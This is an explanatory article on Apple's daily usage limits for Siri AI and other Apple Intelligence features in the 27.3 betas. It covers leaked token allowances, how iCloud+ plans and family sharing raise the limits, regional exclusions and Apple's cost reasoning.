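Users can usually tell whether an image request will count toward the limit. They can expect it to count if they ask Image Playground for a new picture or use one of the three listed tools in Photos. People who build their own shortcuts can also predict fairly well whether a request will count, because they chose the model. Someone using a downloaded shortcut would have to open it to see which model it uses.

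It is harder to tell which Siri AI requests count. Apple's examples cover setting a timer and requests that clearly take several steps, but not the many questions in between. Apple says it will notify users when they reach the Siri AI limit, and IT之家 reports that the 27.3 beta also warns them when they are getting close. Both notices are about the day's total, so users can't use them to work out whether their next question will count.

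In other companies' apps, the developer decides whether to label the features that use Apple's server. A careful developer might do so, but Apple's instructions don't require it.

The Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, under Privacy & Security in the Settings app, lists requests that the device sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those that began on an Apple Watch. Users have to turn the report on first and can then export it as a file.

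The report can help users find out which habits rely on the server, but it isn't a usage meter. Apple designed it to show where data goes, and it can include requests to outside AI services that the user has connected to Siri or Image Playground. It may omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

Another rough check is to turn off the internet connection and try the feature again. If it still works, the device can handle the request alone. It may not do so once it is back online, though, because the orchestrator might send the same request to a more capable model.

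## How use is counted and how large the free allowance is

Apple has published rules for counting use, but no numbers. People who examined test versions of iOS 27.3 and macOS 27.3 put the free allowance for Siri AI at 20 units a day on each device. That might cover only about ten questions, because a single question can use two units.

### The published rules

Each device has its own free allowance, with a separate limit for each category of features. Someone who runs out of image requests on an iPhone can still ask Siri AI a complicated question on the same phone, or make more images on an iPad. But people can't move unused requests between devices or categories.

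The limits reset every day around midnight, and unused allowance doesn't carry over, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s iOS 27.3 beta adds daily usage limits for Siri AI* (2026). The wait therefore depends on when someone reaches a limit, from about 15 hours at 9 a.m. to about an hour at 11 p.m.

The allowance usually resets at midnight where the user is. But MacDailyNews says Apple sometimes goes by the country or region of the Apple Account, or by the time zone of the person who bought a shared family plan. If a father in California buys the plan, his daughter at college in New York would have to wait until 3 a.m. for the family's extra requests to reset.

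Users get a notification when they are close to a limit and another when they reach it. People with a large enough iCloud+ plan use up the device's free allowance before using the plan's extra requests. IT之家 cautioned in November that Apple was still testing these rules and could change them.

Apple calls the Siri AI limit "generous" but gives no number for it. It may vary the limits depending on how complex requests are and how busy its servers are.

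### Unreasonable use

Apple's usage terms also allow it to restrict use that it considers unreasonable, even if a person stays within the daily limits. A daily limit ends at midnight, but the terms set no end date for these restrictions. In serious cases, Apple can terminate a person's access to Apple Intelligence.

Apple considers "patterns of use", among other factors, but doesn't define the term. It also says it may restrict "automated" use. Taken literally, this would cover ordinary uses of Shortcuts, such as summarising the day's calendar every morning. Apple probably means scripts that send requests in bulk, so the developer who sent hundreds of test requests from a Mac in one day would be a more likely target than somebody with a morning summary. But Apple hasn't said which automated uses it would restrict.

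The terms also let Apple decide at any time which features have limits and how large those limits are. It can impose new limits "without notice or liability", and people accept any change to the terms by continuing to use Apple Intelligence. So even if a leaked allowance is correct, Apple could change it later. Many online services have similar terms, and they don't mean that Apple plans to cut anybody off.

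### The figures from beta 2

On 26 November, La Rocco reported in *KI-Kontingente im Detail* the daily allowances that pdfu, a developer and leaker, had posted on X. Levytam (2026) writes in *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* that the figures come from the second beta of iOS 27.3.

The unit is a usage token. According to Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026), each device gets these free tokens every day:

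- 20 for Siri AI
- 10 for Image Playground and the photo editing tools
- 5 for the AFM Cloud model in Shortcuts
- 5 for third-party apps that use Apple's server models

Apple has not confirmed any of these allowances, and pdfu found separate allowances for each category in only 16 regions, including the United States.

Each of Apple's usage tokens authorises a single connection to Private Cloud Compute, as La Rocco explains. Other AI companies usually use "token" to mean a fragment of text, and they charge more for longer questions and answers. Under Apple's system, a ten-word question and a request to summarise a long document could use the same number of tokens. This fits the advice Apple's staff gave on the company's developer forum to send fewer, longer requests.

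It also means that a developer who chooses the deepest level of reasoning might not use up a customer's allowance any faster, even though the longer computation costs Apple more. Apple could still deduct extra tokens for such requests, since it reserves the right to consider complexity, but pdfu's description doesn't include any extra deduction.

### How Apple can count requests without reading them

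Devices collect their tokens in batches of five from a server called the Token Granting Service, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Napi korlátot kap az Apple Intelligence és a Siri* (2026). This server can identify the user but doesn't have access to the request. The request goes to Private Cloud Compute, which can't connect it to a particular person.

This is a plausible explanation of how Apple can keep a daily total for each device without recording who asked what, which its privacy page doesn't cover. Apple can count the tokens as it issues them. The server that does the AI work then only has to check that a token is valid, not identify whose it is.

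The same separation would make it harder for Apple to judge whether one person's requests are unusually complex, which is one of the factors in its usage terms. Apple's best measure is probably the number of tokens a person collects, since someone who asks for long chains of actions will need more of them than someone who asks the same number of simple questions.

Collecting tokens in fives may also make the count slightly imprecise. All of pdfu's allowances are multiples of five, so a device would collect at most four batches a day for Siri AI and one for Shortcuts. If Apple deducts a whole batch as soon as the device collects it, a phone that uses two of the five tokens before midnight might lose the other three. This wouldn't happen if Apple deducts tokens only as the device uses them, but it is unclear which method Apple uses.

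### Why one question can cost several tokens

pdfu's example is a request to find a bookshop that is open now, which costs two tokens. Gizchina explains that Siri may have to plan the task, run a tool and then write an answer, and that each of these steps can require its own trip to the server. For the bookshop, the sequence is probably something like this:

1. The device sends the question to Private Cloud Compute, where a model works out that it needs a list of nearby bookshops and their opening hours. This costs the first token.
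2. The device runs the search. This step doesn't need Apple's server model, so it costs nothing.
3. The device sends the results to Private Cloud Compute, where the model picks a shop that is still open and writes the answer. This costs the second token.

With 20 tokens, a person could ask ten such questions a day, or fewer if the questions took more steps. If Apple's example of an advanced request, the text to Mark about the party, took four trips, five such requests would use up the day's allowance.

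Marteklas (2026), in *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy*, reports that starting a new conversation with Siri AI in the beta uses at least one token, even if the user never sends anything. She says this could be a bug. If it isn't, and the opening token is added to the two for the bookshop question, each question asked in a new conversation uses three tokens, so a person can ask six and have two tokens left. Somebody who asks all the questions in one conversation uses the opening token only once and can ask nine. On these figures, people worried about the limit would do better to stay in the same conversation.

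The bookshop question also complicates the distinction between everyday and advanced requests. MacDailyNews gives several criteria for an advanced request:

- It uses information from more than one app.
- It asks for several different things.
- It summarises photos or attachments.
- It acts on many emails, notes or photos at once.
- It creates new content.

Asking for an open bookshop is a single request that doesn't involve summarising or creating anything, and most people would call it simple. The criteria are only examples, so they don't outright contradict pdfu's figure, but users who rely on them to guess how much of their allowance a question will use may well guess wrong.

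The smaller allowances would run out sooner. If every edit in Photos counts as one request, removing strangers from ten pictures would leave nothing for Image Playground. An unsuccessful attempt would presumably count the same as a successful one. A shortcut that calls AFM Cloud once an hour, starting at midnight, would use its fifth request at 4 a.m. and fail at 5 a.m. If Apple treats all third-party apps as one category, as its support page suggests, all such apps on a device would share five requests.

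### From 320 to 20

On 1 and 2 December, several outlets reported that the new allowance was much smaller than the old one. According to Marteklas, a Reddit user found the figures in the system logs of macOS 27.3 beta 2, which record what the computer's software does. The table gives the free allowance for each device, as Marteklas reports it from this analysis. The percentages assume that the old and new figures use the same unit.

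| Category | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 beta 2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 93.75% |
| Image Playground and photo editing | 120 | 10 | 91.7% |
| Cloud models in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 96.4% |

The cut for Shortcuts is larger, though Siri AI has received nearly all the attention. A shortcut that runs every hour would have used only 24 of the old daily allowance of 140.

The two columns may not use the same unit. Marteklas gives the old figures as requests and the new ones as units, and she points out that one complex request can use two or more units. Others don't make this distinction. Kowalski (2026), in *Siri AI's Daily Limit Falls From 320 to 20*, describes a fall from 320 tokens to 20, while Cult of Mac refers to 320 requests.

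This affects how large the cut is for a user. If Apple counted trips to the server in both versions, the number of bookshop questions falls from 160 a day to ten, which is again a cut of 93.75%. If the old limit counted whole questions, however many trips they took, the number falls from 320 to ten, a cut of almost 97%. So if the figures are correct, 93.75% is probably the smallest the cut could be, unless the old limit also counted timers and other simple commands, which the new one leaves out.

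Some independent evidence suggests that the earlier limits were in the hundreds. The developer who used Apple's server model on macOS 27.0.1 in October made about 450 requests before the server refused more. This makes a figure of about 320 believable but doesn't confirm it, because third-party apps are a different category from Siri AI and the software was two versions older than 27.2. If third-party apps now get five tokens a day, that developer's app has lost about 99% of what it could use in October.

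AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) reports that the cut affects everyone, including iCloud+ subscribers. Marteklas gives the example of a person with an iPhone, an iPad, a Mac and a 2 TB plan. Under 27.2, the three devices had a combined 960 requests a day. Under the beta, they have 20 tokens each plus 80 from the plan, or 140 in total, a cut of about 85%.

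By the same figures, people with a single device and the 12 TB plan are the one group that gains. They would have 400 tokens, compared with the 320 that everybody had before. This group is unlikely to be large, because the plan costs $59.99 a month, and the gain disappears if the old 320 were whole questions.

### How reliable the leaked numbers are

The figure of 20 is probably right for the second beta, because another of pdfu's figures agrees with Apple's support page. HardverFokusz.hu reports that figure as a default allowance of zero for AFM Cloud Pro, and Apple lists the model as unavailable without a larger iCloud+ plan.

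The Reddit figures are a better check. They list the extra tokens from each plan as 20, 80, 180 and 380. Apple says these plans raise the limit to as much as 2, 5, 10 and 20 times the free allowance, so the extra tokens should be 1, 4, 9 and 19 times that allowance. Dividing the Reddit figures by these multiples gives a free allowance of exactly 20 tokens each time. This would be strong evidence if the Reddit user read all four numbers in the logs, but it would not be evidence if the user found only the 20 and calculated the rest from Apple's table.

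It is also unclear whether two people found the number separately. Marteklas credits a Reddit user who studied a Mac's logs, but iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) credits pdfu with the comparison between 320 and 20. They may be the same person, or one may have drawn on the other. If they worked independently, one on the iPhone software and the other on the Mac's, 20 is fairly secure. The 320 has less support, because a log from 27.3 wouldn't normally contain an older version's limit, and Marteklas doesn't explain how the Reddit user obtained it.

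The number in the final version is much less certain. Apple might have set the limits low during testing, as companies sometimes do, so that testers would reach them and try out the notifications. It has since sent developers a third beta and a release candidate, and may have changed the allowances in either. If a server hands out the tokens, Apple can probably change the number from one day to the next, or give different people different amounts, without updating the software. Code and logs from beta 2 can show how the system works and what the settings were in November, but not what Apple will allow in January.

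### Reaching the limit in practice

Mahmoud Itani of Macworld found the limit surprisingly easy to reach. He shared a 2 TB plan with his family and used Siri AI on an iPhone, an Apple TV and other devices. According to Gizchina, he hit the limit after a handful of fairly light tasks. iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), a Hungarian summary of his article, mentions sending a message and asking about the weather. After he reached the limit, Siri switched to a weaker model that couldn't do more complex tasks.

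Neither summary gives the time of day he reached the limit or how many requests he had made. He must have reached it very soon after the limits arrived in the beta, since Apple released that version on 16 November and iTouch.hu published its summary on the 19th. The iTouch.hu summary isn't entirely reliable, because it calls 2 TB the largest iCloud+ plan when there are two larger ones.

Itani's experience is hard to reconcile with the other information. Apple says that people can still send simple texts after they reach the limit, and Gizchina suggested a day earlier that someone who only asks Siri about the weather might never reach it. By pdfu's figures, a 2 TB plan raises a single device's allowance to 100 tokens. If Itani's handful of requests was ten, each would have used ten tokens, five times as many as finding a bookshop.

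Several explanations are possible. His relatives may have used most of the 80 tokens that the family shares. The beta may have deducted tokens for every conversation he opened, or counted simple requests by mistake. Or the extra allowance from his plan may not have been working yet, leaving him only the free 20 tokens on each device. At two tokens a request, those would have lasted ten requests, which roughly matches Gizchina's description. The last explanation is the simplest, but neither summary confirms it.

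The test shows that a person can reach the limit without trying to, at least in a beta. It can't show how large the allowance is because, with several people and devices sharing one plan, nobody can calculate the number of tokens from when the notification appeared.

A better test would use one device with no iCloud+ plan and no family sharing. The tester would repeatedly ask for an open bookshop in the same conversation and note when the notification appears. If pdfu's figures are right and opening a conversation uses no tokens, the notification should appear after the tenth question. If opening a conversation uses one token, it should appear after the ninth or during the tenth. The report on Private Cloud Compute requests in the Settings app might also show whether each question took two trips. The two developers who counted their requests came closest to this, but they were measuring third-party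 apps on software older than 27.3.

Many people may never get near 20 tokens. In the Reddit discussion that iMore summarised, some commenters said they use Siri mainly for timers and alarms, and one doubted that people use it often enough to run out. Another hadn't known there was a limit, which would be expected if the limit had been 320. iMore acknowledges that these are the views of a few people who chose to comment. The comments also describe habits that many people formed with the old Siri, which couldn't do much else. If Siri AI leads people to ask for more, ten questions a day will seem like a much smaller allowance.

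## What each iCloud+ plan adds

People who use up their free requests can wait until midnight or pay for a larger iCloud+ plan. Plans of 200 GB or more raise the daily limits to between two and 20 times the free allowance, and a few features require a large enough plan. Apple isn't changing the plans' prices, so people who already pay for 200 GB or more get the higher limits at no extra cost.

### Prices and limits

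| Plan | US price per month | Daily limit for Siri AI and selected features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Home cameras with AI features | Apple One bundle with this storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Free | Standard device limit | Not available | None | None |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard device limit | Not available | None | Individual |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | Available | None | Family |
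| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access | 1 | Premier |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access | 2 | None |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access | 5 | None |

The limits and the AFM Cloud Pro column come from Apple's November table, which Hackett reproduced. *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay* (Velasco, 2026) gives the US prices of the four larger plans. The camera numbers are older and come from the support page Apple published in September.

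Each multiple is the new total, so the 2 TB plan itself supplies only four times the free allowance.

Apple also puts "up to" in front of every multiple, and it can vary the free allowance on which the multiples are based. If Apple cut the Siri AI allowance from 20 tokens to ten on a busy day and the plans shrank in proportion, one iPhone on the 2 TB plan would have at most 50 tokens instead of 100, for the same $9.99 a month. The plan's storage would remain 2 TB.

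The multiples presumably apply to each feature category separately. Going by pdfu's leaked allowances, one device on a 2 TB plan would have up to 100 tokens for Siri AI, 50 for images, 25 for AFM Cloud in Shortcuts and 25 for third-party apps. But Apple labels this row of its table "Select Apple Intelligence Features and Siri AI", and it hasn't said which features "select" leaves out.

Apple One subscribers should get the increase that comes with their bundle's storage, although Apple's table doesn't list the bundles. That would mean no increase for Individual, up to twice the limit for Family and up to five times for Premier. Subscribers can buy more storage separately, but the table doesn't cover combinations such as Premier's 2 TB plus another 2 TB plan.

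The 12 TB plan is the largest available. IT之家, relaying MacRumors, noted that Apple offers no higher AI limit, so a 12 TB subscriber who reaches the limit has to wait for it to reset. Gizchina pointed out that Apple also hasn't announced a plan for people who want more Siri AI but don't need storage.

### The free allowance comes first

A device uses up its own free allowance before it draws on the plan. For example, if someone with one iPhone and a 2 TB plan repeatedly asks Siri AI to find an open bookshop, at two tokens a question, the first ten questions use the iPhone's 20 free tokens and the next 40 use the plan's 80. The person then has to wait before asking a fifty-first.

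If the same person also has a Mac, the Mac has its own 20 free tokens and shares the same 80 with the iPhone, for a total of 120. The iPhone can still use only 100 of them, because it can't use the Mac's free tokens.

This order is better for subscribers than the reverse. If the plan's tokens were used first, relatives on a shared plan would compete for them from the first question of the day, while their own free tokens sat unused. Using the free tokens first also means a plan doesn't help light users. Somebody who asks eight bookshop questions a day needs 16 tokens and never uses any of the plan's 80, and unused tokens don't carry over to the next day.

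Here is roughly what a person with one device would need, assuming that every question costs two tokens:

| Siri AI questions on a typical day | Smallest sufficient plan |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | No plan |
| 11 to 20 | 200 GB |
| 21 to 50 | 2 TB |
| 51 to 100 | 6 TB |
| 101 to 200 | 12 TB |

People don't have to choose a plan in advance. Apple presents an upgrade as an alternative to waiting for the reset, so it probably takes effect the same day, and someone who runs out at 3 p.m. could upgrade to 200 GB and continue. Moving up from the 50 GB plan costs an extra $2 a month.

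According to Khan (2026), in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited*, the reset time follows the time zone of the user's Apple Account region, even when the user is travelling. Someone with a Japanese account who visits New York in December would get new requests at 10 a.m., when it is midnight in Tokyo. People who aren't signed in to an account wait about 24 hours instead. They presumably can't use a plan's extra requests, because Apple couldn't link their device to a subscription.

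### Sharing a plan with family

Family members on a shared iCloud+ plan keep separate accounts and private files, as Apple's *Share iCloud+ with your family* explains, but they share the storage. They also share the extra AI requests on a first-come, first-served basis.

How much this gives each person depends on how Apple applies the multiple. Suppose four relatives share a 2 TB plan and each has one iPhone with 20 free Siri AI tokens:

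- If the plan adds a single pool of 80 tokens, the family has 4 × 20 + 80 = 160 tokens a day.
- If Apple multiplies every iPhone's allowance by five, the family has 4 × 100 = 400.

The rules that accompany Apple's table suggest that family members share a pool of extra use. The table alone is ambiguous, because "Up to 5× Standard Device Limit" could reasonably be read as 100 tokens on every phone. According to 凤凰网's *苹果测试Siri AI每日限额* (2026), a Chinese summary of MacRumors' coverage, family members draw from one common pool in the order they use it. Gizchina, Velasco and IT之家 also describe shared use. Their reports aren't independent, since they all describe the same Apple rules and at least two rely on MacRumors. IT之家 also wrongly labels the 50 GB plan as free. Still, none of them describes a separate increase for each device.

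The reset rule is also consistent with a shared pool. If relatives in different places use the same pool, Apple needs to reset it by a single time zone, that of the person who bought the plan. Separate allowances could each reset at local midnight.

The family's total is much more likely to be 160 tokens than 400. Pooling alone doesn't prove this, because Apple could make the pool larger for larger families. A pool of 320 tokens would also be first come, first served, and would bring the total to 400. But in Marteklas's example of a person with three devices, the 2 TB plan's 80 tokens count only once, which is evidence against a larger pool. The 160 figure depends partly on a leak, though the evidence for a pool doesn't.

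The words "up to" also make sense on this reading. One family member can have 100 tokens, five times the standard limit, if the other three use none of the pool, but all four can't have 100 on the same day.

The next table shows the Siri AI tokens available each day if the pool stays the same size however many people share it.

| Plan | One iPhone | Four iPhones in total | Six iPhones in total |
|---|---|---|---|
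| No plan or 50 GB | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| 200 GB | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 TB | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 6 TB | 200 | 260 | 300 |
| 12 TB | 400 | 460 | 500 |

The advertised multiples therefore overstate what a family gets. For four people with a phone each, the 2 TB plan doubles the total rather than multiplying it by five, and the 12 TB plan multiplies it by a little under six rather than 20. Six people who share 200 GB gain about three tokens each, enough for one more bookshop question with one token left over.

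An equal split is also unlikely. If a teenager in the family of four asks 50 bookshop questions before dinner, those questions use the teenager's own 20 tokens and the entire pool. The other three then have only their free allowances for the rest of the day. No published rule lets the person who pays reserve part of the pool for anyone. A heavy user who also owns an iPad could leave more of the pool for the others by switching to it after using 20 tokens on the phone, but most people won't keep track of their tokens.

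A family member whose phone is too old for Apple Intelligence has no free allowance and uses none of the shared pool. If only two of the four phones support Apple Intelligence, the family has 120 tokens instead of 160, but each of the two people who can use them has more.

Relatives can also buy separate plans. Four 200 GB plans cost $11.96 a month and would give each person up to 40 tokens. The total of 160 is the same as on a shared 2 TB plan at $9.99, but with separate plans nobody can use up anybody else's share. The shared plan offers more storage for less money and suits a family with one heavy user. If all four want 100 tokens, four separate 2 TB plans would cost $39.96, about $20 less than one shared 12 TB plan.

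### What the extra use costs

A rough way to compare the plans is to divide each plan's monthly price by the number of tokens it adds per day. The last column is for people who already pay for the next smaller plan, so it includes only the additional price and tokens.

| Plan | Siri AI tokens added per day | Monthly price per added daily token | The same for an upgrade from the next smaller plan |
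|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | 20 | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| 2 TB | 80 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 6 TB | 180 | $0.17 | $0.20 |
| 12 TB | 380 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

On the 200 GB plan, $0.15 a month buys one extra token a day, or about 30 tokens, so each token costs about half a cent and a bookshop question about a cent. Few people will pay this little per token, because they would have to use all 20 extra tokens every day. Someone who uses only five of them a day pays four times as much for each one.

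The 2 TB plan has the lowest price per token. The 6 TB plan costs three times as much but only doubles the limit, so the step from 2 TB to 6 TB is the worst value for someone interested only in AI. This ranking doesn't depend on the leaked figure of 20, because a different allowance, such as 50, would change every plan's price per token by the same proportion.

The three largest plans all cost almost exactly $5 per terabyte of storage, while the 200 GB plan costs about $15 per terabyte. Going from 2 TB to 12 TB gives six times the storage for six times the price, but only four times the AI limit on a single device. Apple seems to have set higher AI limits for larger plans without making them proportional to price.

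These prices overstate the cost of the AI use, because subscribers also get storage and the other iCloud+ features for the same money. They are also based only on Siri AI. If the plans raise the leaked allowances for images, Shortcuts and third-party apps by the same multiples, they add twice as many tokens in total, at half the price per token.

How much someone effectively pays for the AI depends on why they bought the plan. A photographer who needs 2 TB for a picture library gets the 80 tokens at no extra cost, while someone with an almost empty iCloud account who upgrades only to ask Siri more questions pays the full $9.99 for them. Most subscribers fall somewhere in between, and the price can't be divided fairly between storage and AI without knowing what each is worth to them.

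### AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts

AFM Cloud Pro is available in Shortcuts only with a plan of 200 GB or more. Other users can still build shortcuts with the ordinary AFM Cloud model or the on-device model.

This could be a problem for people who download other people's shortcuts. If a shortcut uses AFM Cloud Pro, someone with the 50 GB plan would have to open it and choose a different model before it would work. Switching models may make little difference for a simple job, such as summarising a short note, but it would matter more for the long, complicated tasks that Apple designed the Pro model to handle.

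The table doesn't make clear how much Pro use each plan includes. Apple lists "access" for 200 GB and "up to 5× access" for 2 TB. The multiple can't refer to the free allowance, which is zero, so Apple most likely means five times what the 200 GB plan includes. If so, moving from 200 GB to 2 TB would increase Pro use up to fivefold, while the Siri AI limit on a single device would rise only two and a half times, from twice the standard limit to five times. Someone who relies heavily on automations would have a better reason to upgrade than someone who mostly talks to Siri.

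Apple may instead have reused the multiples from the row above. It hasn't published how many Pro requests any plan allows, so subscribers can't check.

The restriction applies only to Shortcuts, where non-subscribers can't select AFM Cloud Pro for an automation. Apple's table doesn't list the model as subscriber-only in Siri AI, so non-subscribers may still get some answers from it when they ask Siri a difficult question.

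### Home cameras

The AI features for security cameras require an iCloud+ plan with at least 2 TB of storage. They write descriptions of recorded video, let people search their clips and pick out the noteworthy ones, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New iOS 27* (2026). A user could, for example, search for the clip of a parcel delivery.

Apple limits these features by the number of cameras rather than by requests per day. In September, it listed one camera for the 2 TB plan, two for 6 TB and five for 12 TB, and warned that the numbers could change. It didn't mention any limit on the number of clips processed. A camera on a busy street probably costs Apple far more to serve than one in a quiet garden, but both count equally toward the limit.

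A household with one camera pays $9.99 a month. Adding a second requires the 6 TB plan, which costs $20 more a month. A household with three cameras needs the 12 TB plan at $59.99 a month, the same price it would pay for five. No plan covers more than five cameras.

Per camera, the 2 TB plan is again the cheapest, at about $10, compared with $15 on the 6 TB plan and $12 on the 12 TB plan if the household uses all five cameras.

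The limit affects only the AI features, so a camera without AI descriptions can still record through HomeKit Secure Video.

### Countries with different rules

Apple won't raise the Siri AI limit for iCloud+ subscribers in some places. TecStudio's *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026) reports that Apple's support page excludes Brazil, South Korea and the European Union, as well as the United Kingdom. In these places, a 12 TB subscriber has the same Siri AI limit as someone with no plan, and can only get additional advanced requests by waiting.

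The exclusion affects fewer devices in the European Union for now because Siri AI launched there only on Mac and Vision Pro. It affects British subscribers more, since they can use Siri AI on an iPhone.

The wording that TecStudio reports covers only Siri AI, not image generation, photo editing or AFM Cloud Pro, so a British subscriber with 2 TB may still get up to five times as many pictures from Image Playground. Apple hasn't said so explicitly, so this is a weak reason for people in the four markets to buy a larger plan. It is also unclear whether the rule depends on the country of the Apple Account or on where the person is.

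Apple has given no reason for the exclusions. On 22 November, AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026), an opinion column, accused Apple of being petty towards the UK but conceded that Apple's motive was entirely unclear.

9to5Mac suggested that the decision might be connected to Apple's disputes with regulators in these places. TecStudio rightly treats this as a guess. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the US government sued Apple under competition law in 2024 and American subscribers still get the increase. Apple hasn't said whether the exclusions are temporary.

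Canada may have the same rule as the United States, where the 50 GB plan doesn't raise the limit. Right after describing the British exclusion, Gizchina wrote that in Canada "the cheapest paid tier gets no extra access either." Canada would differ from the United States only if this meant the 200 GB plan rather than the 50 GB plan, and nothing else in the article suggests that. Canadians with 200 GB or more can probably expect the normal increases, but they should check Apple's page for their country before they upgrade.

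pdfu found separate allowances for each category in 16 regions. This finding concerns how Apple divides the free allowance, not what a plan adds to it, so a country outside the 16 could still get the iCloud+ increases. Apple might have been introducing the separate allowances gradually during testing, or it might use a single combined allowance elsewhere. Its own description of separate limits doesn't restrict them to particular countries.

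## Why Apple charges for heavy use, and the objections

Apple tells customers that it limits use because the features need powerful server models and because limits keep the service reliable. It discusses the money mainly with investors. In July, it told them that heavy users would be able to move to larger iCloud+ plans, but that it didn't yet have a complete plan for the computing costs.

### Apple's stated reasons

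In its June announcement, Apple said only that some features have limits because they run on powerful server models. Apple's September support page adds that limits "ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone", and the November version keeps this explanation. Neither version says that server models are expensive, though readers can easily infer it.

The reliability argument makes sense up to a point. Apple has a finite number of servers, so if a few people sent thousands of requests a day, everybody else might have to wait longer. A daily limit caps the total demand Apple has to plan for.

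But a daily limit is a blunt way to prevent overload. Servers are under the most strain at the busiest hour, while the limit treats a request at 4 a.m. the same as one at 6 p.m. Someone who used up the allowance before dawn, when the servers were half idle, would still have to wait until midnight. Apple's rate limits for apps deal with sudden peaks more directly.

Reliability also can't explain why Apple sells higher limits. A subscriber with 20 times the standard limit can put 20 times the load on the servers. The service stays reliable only if the extra money pays for more capacity, or if few subscribers use their full limit. Cost must therefore be a large part of the explanation.

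### What Cook told investors

During Tim Cook's last earnings call as Apple's chief executive, on 30 July 2026, Goldman Sachs analyst Michael Ng asked him whether Siri AI would help sell iPhones over the holidays. Ng also asked what Apple had learned from use of the public beta about computing costs and its ability to recover some of them through iCloud+.

Cook spent most of his answer on how well the beta had gone. On costs, he said it was early and he didn't "want to say that we have a complete plan for that", according to the transcript in Snell's *One last time, this is Tim* (2026). He expected some people to use Siri AI a lot, and said they would be able to "buy up the stack on iCloud Plus" and Apple would see how many did.

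MacRumors' *Apple Plans Paid iCloud+ Upgrades for Heavy AI Users* (2026) suggested this might mean add-ons sold specifically for AI use. Cook's words could be read that way, but he was clearer later in the call. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would force Apple to invest more in equipment. Cook replied that Apple used both its own data centres and other companies', and was spending "quite a bit more" on AI. He added that people who used Siri AI a lot could "move up on an iCloud plan", and that the balance between the costs and this income was still uncertain.

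Apple's November table matches the second answer. It offers larger storage plans and no AI add-on.

John Ternus, who succeeded Cook, discussed the subject again on the next call, on 2 November. *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026) reported that Ternus described Siri AI and photo editing as free features with usage limits, and said iCloud+ would later offer paid access to more use. Apple published the table two weeks later.

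### What AI costs Apple

Apple doesn't publish a figure for its AI spending. Cook told Mohan that some of it is in operating expenses, which include research, and some is elsewhere in the accounts, such as in the cost of providing services.

Apple's operating expenses were $19.1 billion in the June quarter, about $3.6 billion (23%) more than a year earlier. Apple attributed the increase to research and development, though not all of its research is about AI. In November, *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) put the next level of operating expenses at up to $20.8 billion a quarter.

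Apple spends much less on buildings and equipment than companies that build large AI data centres. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of Apple's annual report, puts the company's capital spending for the year at $9.04 billion, under 2% of the $479 billion in revenue that Apple (2026) reported for the same year. Oracle, which rents out computing power, spent more than three times Apple's annual capital spending in one quarter.

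According to Cape Fear Advisors, Apple's AI bills are mostly rent and licences, on a schedule that runs to 2030, which makes the cost of one more Siri request harder to work out. If Apple pays a fixed rent for a certain number of servers, an extra request costs almost nothing until those servers are full. If the rent depends on use, every request adds to the bill, and the case for a tight daily limit is stronger. Apple hasn't said which arrangement applies.

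Siri gets 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Rijo. As an illustration, if every request needed a server and cost a tenth of a cent, the bill would be $2.5 million a day, or about $230 million a quarter. At one cent each, it would be about $2.3 billion a quarter.

Apple's services revenue, which includes iCloud+, the App Store and Apple Music, was $31.6 billion in the September quarter (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*). The lower bill would be a negligible 0.7% of that, and the higher one a significant share, at about 7%. The true figure could be below this range, because the 2.5 billion requests presumably include timers and other simple commands, or above it, because one difficult question can require several calls to the server.

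The same number also suggests that most people are not heavy users. Apple has a little over 2.5 billion active devices, so the average is about one Siri request per device per day. That includes many devices that can't run Siri AI, and people may ask more of the new assistant than of the old one. Still, the average supports Cook's view that the issue is a minority who will "use it a lot".

### What Apple hopes to earn

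Services are Apple's most profitable business. In the June quarter, Apple kept 75.6% of services revenue after the direct costs of providing them, compared with 40.1% for products. Services growth has slowed from 16% in the March quarter to 12% in June and 9.8% in September. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, mainly blamed exchange rates for the slowdown up to June.

*He admit it!* (Snell, 2026), a set of notes on the November call, points out that Ternus and Parekh both singled out iCloud+. Snell sees it turning from a storage plan into a general membership for Apple's online services. In 100 countries it now includes Apple TV and Apple Arcade, Apple's video and games subscriptions. On this view, higher AI limits are one more reason to join or upgrade.

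If ten million people moved from the 200 GB plan to the 2 TB plan because of Siri AI, each paying $7 more a month, Apple would take in an extra $210 million a quarter, before the cost of the extra storage. That would roughly cover the server bill if each request cost a tenth of a cent, but less than a tenth of the bill if each request cost one cent.

Subscribers who already pay for 2 TB get the higher limit at no extra charge, so Apple takes on extra cost without receiving new revenue from them. It presumably hopes they will be less likely to cancel. The plan looks designed as much to make iCloud+ more attractive as to make heavy users cover the cost of their use.

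Siri AI could still reduce Apple's profit margins. Parekh said in November that Apple would include its cloud costs in its cost of services, and that this would affect the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Apple expected that margin to fall from 47.9% in the September quarter to between 45% and 46% in the December quarter. Snell attributes the expected fall to memory chip prices, so it isn't a measure of Siri AI's cost.

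### Limits at other AI companies

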